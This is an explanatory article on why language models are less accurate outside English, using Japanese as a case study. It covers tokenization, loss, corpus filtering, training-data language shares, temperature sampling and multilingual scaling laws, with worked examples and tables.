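# Why language models are more accurate in some languages than others: training text, tokenization and the case of Japanese

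## What a language model learns from text, and what counts as a lower-resource language

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use large language models. Developers build these by running a huge quantity of writing, mostly from the web, through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The models can answer questions and translate in dozens of languages. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, reports that most major models do worse outside English, especially in languages with little digital text. Japanese is a useful test case because it has more web text than almost any other language but still only a small fraction of what English has.

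### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word, a character or a single byte. A fixed program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For example, after "The cat drank", a model might give "milk" a probability of 0.5, "water" 0.2 and "Tuesday" almost zero.

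A language model learns by predicting the next token in real text. The training program gives the model a stretch of writing, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability slightly. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The model is not given rules of grammar, but it learns grammar because doing so improves its predictions. For example, a model predicts English better if it gives a higher probability to "drinks" after "the cat" and to "drink" after "the cats". It learns facts, such as that cats drink milk, for the same reason.

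In Japanese the sentence is 猫が牛乳を飲んだ。 (*Neko ga gyūnyū o nonda*, word for word "cat *ga* milk *o* drank"). The particle *ga* marks the cat as the drinker, and *o* marks the milk as the drink. The verb comes last, so the model has to predict it from the drink. English text gives a model little training in this, because in English the verb comes before the drink and the model predicts the drink from it.

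The usual measure of how well a model predicts is its loss, the average prediction error on text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens, the formula is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, the one that really came next. In words, loss is the average negative log probability of the correct token, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a correct token with probability 1 adds nothing to the error, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. The table works this through with invented probabilities, treating each word or particle as one token and starting from the second token of each sentence.

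| English token | Probability | Error | Japanese token | Probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.02 | 3.91 | が (*ga*) | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| drank | 0.01 | 4.61 | 牛乳 (milk) | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| milk | 0.50 | 0.69 | を (*o*) | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| . | 0.40 | 0.92 | 飲んだ (drank) | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| | | | 。 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| **Average** | | **2.53** | | | **2.02** |

The errors add up to about 10.1 in both languages. The Japanese average is lower only because the total is divided by five tokens instead of four. Loss per token is therefore a poor way to compare two languages, though it works well for comparing two versions of a model on the same text.

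### Pretraining, post-training and test scores

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The text needs no human annotation, so developers can use ordinary web pages. The model learns most of a language's words and grammar at this stage, along with most of the facts that people write down in that language.

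A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text and has not been trained to be helpful, so it may well follow a question with another question, as an exam paper would. Researchers get around this by putting solved examples before each test item. *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a project that adapts open models to African languages, used five examples for most tasks and eight for mathematics.

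Post-training teaches the pretrained model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. It depends on examples of requests with good replies, which hardly exist in many languages. The Aya Dataset, a well-known collection, has 204,000 human-written pairs of prompts and replies in 65 languages. In *BYOL*, a Microsoft project for bringing small languages into models, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) point out that 688 of these pairs are in Chichewa, a major language of Malawi. They made up for the shortage mostly by machine-translating about 350,000 English examples. Post-training can also raise some scores and lower others. When Yu and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 12B in African languages, the post-trained version scored 36.5 on mathematical word problems, against 24.1 for the base model, but its translation score fell from 52.5 to 47.8. Comparisons between languages are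 therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether researchers tested the base or the post-trained version.

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. The score is often the percentage of items the model gets right. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing scores about 25% on average. Many multiple-choice tests never require the model to write a sentence, because the scoring program only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. A model can therefore do well on them in a language it cannot write. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, a Meta project on translation for 1,600 languages, found that many existing models can interpret poorly supported languages but often fail to produce text that even remotely resembles them.

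Faults in a test can also look like faults in the model. Zamir and colleagues used twelve benchmarks in Chichewa and Māori, only three of which were prepared by professional translators. The other nine were machine-translated, so some wrong answers may be due to bad translations. A test may also cover only part of a language. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measured grammar in many languages with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one detail that makes one of them ungrammatical. Every pair tested agreement, such as a verb matching its subject. The authors caution that agreement is a small part of grammar and that scores are less certain for languages with few pairs.

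### What "resource level" means

The resource level of a language is the amount of digital material in it available for building language technology. Researchers do not agree on how to measure it. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a survey of 150 research papers, found definitions based on the number of speakers, the number of experts, the lack of basic software, and several kinds of missing data. The most common data criterion was a lack of labelled data, at 39.8%, compared with 1.7% for a lack of digitised text. This emphasis on labelled data seems out of date for large language models, since pretraining uses digitised text and needs no labels.

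It helps to keep three materials apart:

- Unlabelled text is ordinary writing, such as news stories and forum posts. Pretraining uses it.
- Labelled data is text to which people have added something, for instance the grammatical role of each word, or the right answer to a question. Tests need it, and the prompts and replies of post-training belong here too.
- Parallel text is the same content in two languages, aligned sentence by sentence or document by document. Translation systems learn from it.

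A language can have a lot of one kind of data and little of another. Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, has so little web text that Zamir and colleagues judged it impossible to train a model on it directly. But the Nunavut legislature publishes its proceedings in Inuktitut and English, which provides 1.3 million pairs of sentences. An earlier Meta project, No Language Left Behind, classed a language as high-resource for translation if it had at least a million pairs, so Inuktitut would qualify. Japanese has plenty of web text but little of some kinds of labeled data. For example, FrameNet is a database of sentences labeled with the kind of situation each verb describes. Its Japanese counterpart has 3,130 examples with verbs, about 3.2% of the English number, according to *FrameEOL* (2025).

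The best-known classification combines two of the three materials. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorted almost 2,500 languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages. The Wikipedia count was a proxy for the amount of unlabelled text. Class 0, "The Left-Behinds", has 2,191 languages with almost no labelled or unlabelled data, while Class 5, "The Winners", has seven languages.

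These classes are still widely used, but Zamir and colleagues object that they predate large language models. Their alternative groups languages by word count in *FineWeb2* (2025), a cleaned collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages. The lowest tier covers languages with up to 5 million words, the next up to 2 billion and the third up to 100 billion. Languages above that are high-resource. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026), a multilingual test of models that handle images and text, provides some evidence that the older classes predict little. They were the weakest of the explanatory factors, with an average correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.37 for the number of native speakers.

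### Where Japanese stands

About 125 million people speak Japanese, nearly all of them in Japan. The polite question コーヒーを召し上がりましたか。 (*Kōhī o meshiagarimashita ka*) shows the features of Japanese that matter most for language models. It uses three scripts. コーヒー, "coffee", is in katakana, which writers use mainly for foreign words. 召 and 上 are kanji, characters that came from Chinese, and the rest is hiragana, which spells out particles and word endings. No spaces separate the words, so software has to work out where each one ends. The sentence also has no subject, because Japanese speakers leave out what the listener can infer. The verb is an honorific, a form that shows respect to the person eating or drinking. A translator working into English has to supply the subject, as in "Did you have some coffee?" or "Did the professor have some coffee?", and will probably lose the respect. *Specification-Aware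 Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) notes that translation between Japanese and English typically involves major changes to sentence structure, while translation between English and other European languages often needs few.

Standard classifications place Japanese among the languages with the most resources. Joshi and colleagues put it in class 5, their highest, with English, Spanish, German and French. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) counts it as high-resource because it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Japanese has 331 billion words in *FineWeb2*, more than three times the minimum for Zamir and colleagues' top tier.

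Languages in the top class can still have very different amounts of data. Joshi and colleagues counted each labelled dataset as one unit whatever its size, so being in class 5 doesn't show how close Japanese is to English in resources. *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of multilingual search, merges classes 4 and 5 into one "high" level, which includes English, Japanese and Basque, a language with fewer than a million speakers.

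Japanese can be called lower-resource in comparison with English. *Language Data Visualization*, by the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, puts English web text at about 11.5 trillion words, roughly 35 times the Japanese figure. Neither number is exact. The English one comes from dividing 15 trillion tokens by an assumed 1.3 tokens per word. The Japanese one depends on how the counting software divides text into words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which counted words by the spaces between them, warns that its own sizes for Japanese may mislead. Among the languages in *FineWeb2*, which leaves out English, Japanese ranks third by words, fourth by disk space and fifth by number of documents, but it has far less text than English by any reasonable count.

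A lower-resource language is one with little usable digital text compared with English. The term is a matter of degree, and some authors use it loosely. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) describes Japanese and Hebrew as similarly underrepresented relative to English and Chinese. This fits poorly with two classifications. Joshi and colleagues put Hebrew two classes below Japanese, and *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), which groups languages by their text in FineWeb2 and by how well models handle them, puts Hebrew in its middle group and Japanese in its top group.

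Japanese and English both have far more text available than Bambara, the most widely spoken language of Mali. Yu and colleagues searched large web collections for African text and found 8.8 million tokens of Bambara. Japanese has more than 37,000 times as much, and the true gap is wider because the Japanese figure counts words, and a word usually takes at least one token. The project required 90 million tokens of a language for its main models, so Bambara was included only in a larger version covering 50 African languages, which was trained on the same Bambara text five times.

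All these figures describe the text that exists, which can differ from the text a model is trained on. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* sorted languages by their presence in Common Crawl because no developer of the models it tested had released the training data, and it warns that real exposure may differ substantially between model families. A developer can filter out much of a language's web text, or repeat the little there is, so a language's training share, the fraction of a model's training tokens in that language, may be far from its share of the web.

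## How much training text each language gets

To turn web pages into training data, a developer picks out the languages it wants, removes bad or repeated text, and decides how often to use the remaining text in training. A language can lose text at each step. Filtering removes most of the Japanese text on the web, but in some models the developer's choice of how much of each language to use has cut the Japanese share much further.

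### From web pages to a corpus

Many large text collections start from Common Crawl's snapshots, which each hold billions of web pages. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues, 2024) describes a Japanese corpus made from 21 snapshots from 2020 to 2023. The snapshots held 63.4 billion pages, about 4% of them in Japanese. The finished corpus kept 8.5% of the Japanese text, measured in characters.

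| After this step | Pages (millions) | Characters (billions) | Characters kept from the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding Japanese pages | 2,686 | 3,684 | |
| Quality filtering | 646 | 1,203 | 33% |
| Removing duplicates | 186 | 353 | 29% |
| Blocking unwanted websites | 173 | 313 | 89% |
| Tidying punctuation and footers | 173 | 312 | 99.8% |

A program can identify a page's language more accurately after stripping out the page's code, but stripping is slow, and about 95% of the pages were not Japanese. Okazaki and colleagues therefore ran a quick check first, keeping only pages whose code declared them to be Japanese or whose title looked Japanese. This made the early steps about 15 times faster but lost about 3.3% of the Japanese pages.

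Japanese is easy to recognise because almost no other language uses hiragana. Smaller languages can lose much more text when documents are sorted by language. Meta used a tool that sorts documents into 176 languages for its Llama 3 models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A page in any other language has no correct category, so the tool can only mislabel it or give it a low confidence score. Common Crawl has been working with language communities to improve identification, and together they built CommonLID, a test of how well programs identify 109 languages in web text.

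Some developers leave a language out altogether. Okazaki and colleagues list four well-known collections with no Japanese text: Pile-CC, ROOTS, Dolma and RedPajama-Data-v2. ROOTS has none even though it is multilingual.

Okazaki and colleagues found no standard way to judge the quality of Japanese text, so they wrote their own filtering rules and adjusted them by reading what the rules deleted. They dropped pages with fewer than 400 characters and pages with less than 20% hiragana, which ordinary sentences need for particles. They also dropped pages with more than half their characters in katakana, which were probably lists of product names. The filtering removed most online shops from the corpus.

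Filtering rules written for English can fail on other languages. C4, an English collection, drops lines with four words or fewer. A program that counts words by the spaces between them would treat a whole line of Japanese as one word and delete it. The multilingual version, mC4, therefore needed different rules. Okazaki and colleagues suggest that researchers in each country should build the corpora for their own languages, because judging text requires knowing the language.

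Common Crawl visits the same sites repeatedly, so its snapshots contain many copies of the same page. Okazaki and colleagues treated two pages as duplicates if they shared roughly 90% of their five-character sequences, and kept the newer one. Fewer than 20% of the pages from around 2020 remained. A count of crawled pages can therefore greatly overstate how much distinct text a language has.

Removing duplicates can also delete good writing. For Llama 3, Meta deleted lines that appeared more than six times in a group of 30 million documents. This removed menus and cookie warnings along with some common, well-written sentences, but Meta kept the rule because its models improved.

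Okazaki and colleagues then blocked sites that often contained offensive expressions or the names of dating services. They set strict limits, accepting that they would lose many harmless sites. They also removed Wikipedia, but only because they planned to add a cleaner copy later.

They lacked the resources to train a separate model for each step, so it is unclear which filters helped. But training on the whole corpus improved Llama 2 13B's Japanese more than training on either of two other Japanese corpora. Other teams got very different amounts of Japanese from the same archive, partly because they used different numbers of snapshots. mC4 has about 240 billion characters, OSCAR 23.01 has 74 billion and CC-100 has 26 billion.

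In a small language, the training text may come from few sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media outlets supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2 and 6.8% of the Khmer pages. They supply only 0.2% of the Chinese pages, because there is so much other Chinese text. Crawling and filtering may also explain some of the difference.

### Shares of the web

*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, gives each language's share of pages in Common Crawl's March 2026 snapshot. The table shows ten of these shares.

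| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72% |
| Korean | 80 | 0.84% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% |
| Thai | 70 | 0.37% |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049% |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% |

A language's share of the training text has little to do with how many people speak it. Tamil has more than 100 times as many speakers as Basque but the same share. Tagalog has a smaller share than either, and *M-GATE* points out that much of the Philippine internet is in English. Hindi and Bengali each have between 0.1% and 1%, and Swahili has less than 0.1%, according to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*.

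The shares were similar in July. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), a review of Persian language data, gives 40.58% for English, 0.70% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic. It warns that these figures count pages, not tokens, so a long page counts as much as a short one. Each page counts only towards its main language. *M-GATE* adds that the language identification program probably misses some text in non-Latin scripts, so the true shares of languages such as Khmer and Tigrinya may be higher.

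English may also be less dominant on the web than in the crawl. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), by OBDILCI, an observatory of online languages, reports that English accounts for 22% of web pages in a sample of the million most visited sites. OBDILCI's program is designed to account for sites that publish in several languages. The crawl still matters more than the web for predicting what a model has learned, since developers can only train on text they have collected.

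### Published training mixtures

Few developers publish how much of their training data is in each language, but Meta did for its Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that 89.70% of the documents were in English and 0.10% were in Japanese. No language except English had more than 0.17%. The language identification program could not label another 8.38%, some of which was computer code. Japanese made up a similar share, 0.11%, of the training data for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. *LLM-jp* (2024) cites this small share as one reason for starting a national project to build Japanese models.

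Common Crawl has about seven English pages for every Japanese page, but Llama 2's training data had about 900 English documents for every Japanese one. Filtering alone cannot explain the difference. Okazaki and colleagues kept about 6.5% of their Japanese pages after filtering. If Meta had kept the same share of Japanese pages and every English page, it would have had only about 110 English pages for each Japanese one. Most of the difference must come from which sources Meta chose and how much it took from each.

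Llama 3 had more text in other languages. Meta put the multilingual share at about 8% of tokens, or roughly 1.2 trillion of the 15.6 trillion used for the largest model. Code made up 17% of the total and mathematics and reasoning 25%, so the other 92% was not all English prose. To choose the multilingual share, Meta trained small models on different mixtures, used them to predict how a large model would do, and looked for a balance between English and multilingual test scores. A developer that cared less about English scores could reasonably have chosen a larger share.

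Apertus, an open Swiss model from 2025, was trained on a very different mixture, with about 40% of its pretraining data in languages other than English. The LLM-jp project went further, training its early models on equal amounts of Japanese and English.

The amount of text a language gets also depends on the size of the whole training set. *UberWeb* (2026), by the data company DatologyAI, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.2 was trained on about 100 billion tokens in each of its main non-English languages, based on a multilingual share of 8% of 9 trillion tokens. DatologyAI's own models had a similar multilingual share, 7.75%, but they were trained on only 1 trillion tokens and covered more languages, so each language got about 6 billion tokens.

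### Estimating the mixtures that developers do not publish

A language model produces text that resembles its training data, so its output gives some evidence of how much of that data was in each language. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, used this to estimate language shares for several open models. They generated 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens from each model, with no prompt except the marker that opens a text, sampling each token from the model's own probabilities. They used a program to identify the language of each sequence, and took each language's share of the sequences as the estimate of its share of the training data.

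A test of the method compared its results for Llama 2 with the language shares that Meta had published. The Kendall rank correlation between the two was 0.77 for the 7B model and 0.80 for the 13B model. This correlation is the fraction of language pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, 0.80 means that the method put 90% of the pairs in the same order as Meta's figures.

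The table gives some of their estimates. The Common Crawl row comes from their own sample of documents longer than 1,000 characters. Japanese needs fewer characters than English to express the same content, so this minimum length may be one reason the row's Japanese share is below the one in *M-GATE*.

| Model or source | English | Chinese | Japanese | English texts per Japanese text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
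| Common Crawl sample | 43.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 50 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 77.7% | 16.2% | 0.8% | 100 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.4% | 180 |
| Sarashina2.2 (Japan) | 73.7% | 2.0% | 21.3% | 3.5 |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japan) | 63.4% | 0.1% | 36.4% | 1.7 |

English has the largest share of the training text in every model, including the two from Japan. Japanese has a smaller share in each of the four models from outside Japan than it has in Common Crawl. A small share can still be a lot of text because the totals are so large. Takase and Honda estimate that Qwen 2.5 was trained on about 144 billion Japanese tokens.

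These percentages are less certain than they look. A rank correlation measures only whether the languages are in the right order, so it would be just as high if every estimate for a small language were three times too large. The order is not fully reliable either. The correlations were 0.61 and 0.63 for two LLM-jp models and 0.71 for OLMo-1B, an open model whose training text is public. Two further runs with Llama 2 13B gave 0.70 and 0.71, below the original 0.80.

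Code is another likely source of error. The identification program has no category for programming languages, and it may well label code as English because many of its keywords are English words. That would inflate the estimated English share for any model trained on a lot of code. The total for Llama 3.1 is at least plausible, since the estimates for all languages other than English add up to 7.7%, close to Meta's 8%, although one figure counts sequences and the other counts tokens.

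The method works best on base models. Post-training changes what a model tends to write, and the correlations for the post-trained versions of Llama 2 were only 0.62 and 0.60. The method is therefore less useful for commercial chatbots, whose developers usually offer only the post-trained version. Takase and Honda also used small models, of 1.8 to 8 billion parameters, to represent each family, and a larger model in the same family may have had a different mixture of training text.

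An earlier method uses the tokenizer instead. Developers build many tokenizers by repeatedly joining the most frequent pairs of pieces in a sample of text, so the order of the joins depends on the languages in the sample. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used this order to estimate the sample's makeup. For the tokens that Meta added when it built the Llama 3 tokenizer, the estimate was 48.5% non-English text and 30.2% code, but the model's own training data was only about 8% multilingual. Developers can use different mixtures for the tokenizer and the model, so this method is a poor guide to how much text in a given language the model was trained on.

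### Temperature sampling

Once the corpora are ready, the developer has to decide how often to draw from each. Drawing in proportion to size gives the smallest languages almost nothing. Drawing equally from all of them would mean repeating the small corpora an enormous number of times. Temperature sampling is a compromise between the two. If language *i* has *n<sub>i</sub>* tokens, the probability of drawing from it is

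$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/\tau}}$$

where τ is a number called the temperature. At τ = 1 the shares are the natural ones. As τ rises they become more equal.

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) used τ = 3.3. Suppose a developer has three corpora of 900 billion, 50 billion and 0.1 billion tokens. Raising these sizes, in billions, to the power 1/3.3 gives about 7.86, 3.27 and 0.50. Dividing each result by their sum, 11.63, gives the new shares. The last column shows how many times the model would go through each corpus in a training run of 1 trillion tokens.

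| Corpus (billion tokens) | Natural share | Share at τ = 3.3 | Passes through the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 94.7% | 67.6% | 0.75 |
| 50 | 5.3% | 28.1% | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 4.3% | about 430 |

The smallest language now has about 400 times its natural share of the training text, but the model trains on the same 0.1 billion tokens about 430 times and learns less with each repetition. A quarter of the largest corpus goes unused.

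Repeating a small corpus also repeats its flaws, such as pages in the wrong language or badly extracted text. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens, keeping English at 40% and varying the number of other languages from 25 to 400. As they added languages, the average loss for the non-English languages rose by up to about 0.1 with temperature sampling but stayed roughly the same with natural shares. They attribute the rise partly to noisy text from the smallest languages and partly to the larger languages getting less text.

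However, natural shares are not clearly better for speakers of a small language. In a run of 100 billion tokens, the smallest corpus in the example would supply only about 10 million. Foroutan and colleagues mention another method, UniMax, which spreads training more evenly across the larger languages and limits how many times a small corpus is repeated. Yu and colleagues used five passes for Bambara. With that limit, the smallest corpus would supply 0.5 billion tokens to the trillion-token run instead of about 43 billion.

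## How prediction error falls as text is added

Extra text lowers a model's loss, but each additional token helps less than the one before. Researchers describe this with scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Developers use them to estimate a large model's loss from runs with smaller ones. Most published scaling laws are based on English text, but two studies have extended them to mixtures of languages.

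### The standard law

The most widely used formula comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who published it in 2022:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- *L* is the loss.
- *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model.
- *D* is the number of tokens in the training run.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Nobody can be sure whether the next sentence will have the cat drinking milk or water, so some error always remains.
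- *A* and α set how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and how fast that part shrinks as the model grows.
- *B* and β do the same for the limited amount of text.

The constants *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β come from fitting the formula to real training runs. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a large study of multilingual training, fitted them for English and got an *E* of 0.67 and exponents of 0.41. The table applies these constants to a model with 1 billion parameters. Its figures are approximate because the published constants are rounded.

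| Training tokens | Loss that always remains | Loss from model size | Loss from limited text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.670 | 0.099 | 0.304 | 1.073 |
| 100 billion | 0.670 | 0.099 | 0.118 | 0.887 |
| 1 trillion | 0.670 | 0.099 | 0.046 | 0.815 |

The first 90 billion extra tokens lower the loss by 0.186, and the next 900 billion lower it by only 0.072. Adding the same amount of text therefore helps far more in a language that has little of it. With these constants, another 10 billion tokens would lower the loss about 400 times as much for a model trained on 10 billion tokens as for one trained on a trillion.

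### What a smaller share costs

The languages in a multilingual model share a limited amount of training, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (He, Benhaim and colleagues, 2024) measured how a smaller share affects loss. The researchers trained more than 100 models, with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 23 languages. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, and they held back 10% of it to measure loss.

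The study sorted the languages into five families: Germanic, Romance, Slavic, Indic and Sino-Tibetan. The labels are loose, since the Sino-Tibetan group contains only Chinese, and the Indic group includes Tamil and three other Dravidian languages, which linguists place in a separate family.

He and colleagues grouped languages by family because text in one language can lower a model's loss in related ones. Spanish text can lower the loss in Catalan, for example, so the Catalan loss depends on more than the Catalan share of the training text. They expected this effect to be much weaker between families. To check, they fixed the Romance share at 20% or 50% and varied how much of the rest was Germanic or Slavic. The Romance loss hardly changed. But when they split the Indic languages between two groups, more text in one group lowered the loss in the other.

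This let them write a law in which the loss of family *i* depends on its own share and on no other family's:

$$L_i = p_i^{-\gamma_i}\,F_i(N,D)$$

Here *F<sub>i</sub>* is the standard law with constants fitted to that family, *D* is the number of training tokens in all languages, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the family's share of the training text, as a fraction. If the family supplies all the text, *p<sub>i</sub>* is 1 and so is the factor in front of the standard law. The factor rises as the share falls, and it rises faster when γ is larger. For Chinese, γ is 0.109, so a share of 25% multiplies the loss by 0.25<sup>−0.109</sup>, or 1.16. The table gives the same calculation for all five families, using the values He and colleagues fitted for models with 397 million parameters.

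| Family | γ | Rise in loss at a 50% share | Rise in loss at a 25% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 0.068 | 5% | 10% |
| Romance | 0.080 | 6% | 12% |
| Slavic | 0.094 | 7% | 14% |
| Sino-Tibetan (Chinese) | 0.109 | 8% | 16% |
| Indic | 0.131 | 10% | 20% |

Offsetting these rises, which come from removing three quarters of the text, would take a much larger model. By the study's constants, tripling the model from 397 million to 1.2 billion parameters lowers the Chinese loss by about 8%, which makes up for only about half of its rise.

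He and colleagues fitted γ using shares of 25% and above, so applying the law to smaller shares is an extrapolation. They later trained models on mixtures with smaller shares, and the law predicted their losses fairly well. At a share of 7.9%, it predicts an Indic loss 1.39 times that of a model trained only on Indic text, and the measured ratio for the smallest model was 1.41. For Chinese at 13%, the predicted ratio is 1.25 and the measured ratio was 1.24.

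The law has to fail as the share approaches zero, because at zero it gives an infinite loss. A real model would still predict something from what it had learned in other languages. He and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The factor also multiplies *E*, so in the formula the penalty for a small share never fades as the training run grows. It should fade, because a quarter of an unlimited supply of text is still unlimited.

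Japanese was not in the study, but it would probably have formed its own family, as Chinese did, because it has no close relative with much text. If Japanese had the same γ as Chinese, its 0.10% share of Llama 2's training text would multiply its loss by about 2.1. This estimate is very uncertain, because that share is about 80 times smaller than the smallest one He and colleagues tested, and Japanese and Chinese are unrelated.

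Raw losses cannot be compared between language families, as with the English and Japanese sentences about the cat. For models trained on a single family, the fitted loss was 0.635 for Indic and 2.829 for Germanic, a difference in scale that He and colleagues attribute to the tokenizer.

The difference in scale also affects which mixture looks best. When He and colleagues minimised the plain sum of the five language families' losses, the best Indic share for the smallest model was 12.4%. It was 29.8% when they first divided each family's loss by that of a model trained on that family alone. The best mixture therefore depends heavily on how much weight the developer gives each language. However, the mixture with 29.8% Indic text gave a total only 0.3% lower than equal shares for all five families.

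### Effective data and repeated text

The law from He and colleagues has no term for repetition, so 100 passes over a small corpus count the same as one pass over a corpus 100 times as large. Longpre and colleagues built their law partly to fix this. They ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They used text from MADLAD-400, a collection based on Common Crawl that covers more than 400 languages, and measured loss in 48 of them. They also used a version of loss designed to depend less on the tokenizer.

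Their law, also called ATLAS, keeps the standard formula but replaces *D* with "effective data", an estimate of how much new text in the target language the whole training run is worth:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = S_\lambda(D_t;U_t) + \sum_{i \in K}\tau_i\,S_\lambda(D_i;U_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\,S_\lambda(D_{\text{other}};U_{\text{other}})$$

The first term covers text in the target language *t*. The sum covers a few other languages, *K*, each with its own weight. Longpre and colleagues used the three that appeared most often alongside the target. The last term covers all remaining languages together. In each term, *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on, *U* is the number of tokens available without repetition, and *S* reduces the value of repeated text. The weight τ is how much a token in another language is worth to the target language.

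As an example with invented weights, suppose a model trains on text equivalent to 2.5 billion new tokens in the target language, 20 billion tokens in a related language weighted at 0.1, and 100 billion tokens in other languages weighted at 0.01. If none of the other text repeats, the effective data is 2.5 + 2 + 1 = 5.5 billion tokens.

The function for repeated text is

$$S_\lambda(D;U) = \begin{cases} D, & D \le U \\ U\left[1 + \dfrac{1-e^{-\lambda(D/U-1)}}{\lambda}\right], & D > U \end{cases}$$

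Every token counts in full during the first pass through a corpus. Each later pass adds less than the one before, and λ sets how quickly the value fades. The passes together are never worth more than 1 + 1/λ times the corpus's size in new text. With λ = 0.5, four passes are worth 1 + (1 − e<sup>−1.5</sup>)/0.5, or about 2.55 corpora of new text, and the limit is 3.

Longpre and colleagues do not report their fitted value of λ, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The table shows how much the answer depends on λ.

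| Passes through the corpus | Worth at λ = 0.1 | Worth at λ = 0.5 | Worth at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.79 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 4.30 | 2.73 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 6.93 | 2.98 | 2.00 |
| 430 | 11.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The last row matches the earlier example of temperature sampling, in which a model went through a corpus of 0.1 billion tokens about 430 times. At λ = 0.5, those 43 billion tokens of training are equivalent to 0.3 billion tokens of new text. Five passes use only 0.5 billion tokens of training and are equivalent to 0.27 billion tokens of new text. The developer could use nearly all of the remaining 42.5 billion tokens of training for other languages, with almost no loss of accuracy in the smallest one.

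Longpre and colleagues compared the laws on training runs they had not used for fitting. They measured accuracy with R², the fraction of the variation in loss that a law accounts for. A perfect law scores 1, and a law that does worse than always predicting the average loss scores below 0.

| Law | Random selection of runs | Largest models | New language mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard law | 0.64 | −0.99 | 0.61 |
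| He and colleagues | 0.67 | −0.65 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, target language only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| ATLAS, with other languages pooled | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| ATLAS, with separate weights for three languages | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Most of the improvement comes from counting text in other languages. On mixtures that were not used to fit the law, ATLAS predicts better than He and colleagues' law only when it gives some of those languages separate weights instead of pooling them all. The comparison somewhat favours ATLAS, because its developers ran the comparison on their own data and tested individual languages, while He and colleagues designed their law for whole language families.

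### How similar the curves are

Longpre and colleagues trained separate models on English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. For each language, they plotted the best combination of model size and amount of text for each computing budget. The six curves were nearly parallel, which they take as a sign that extra text and larger models bring similar returns in all six languages. If some languages were much harder to learn from text than others, their losses would fall at clearly different rates.

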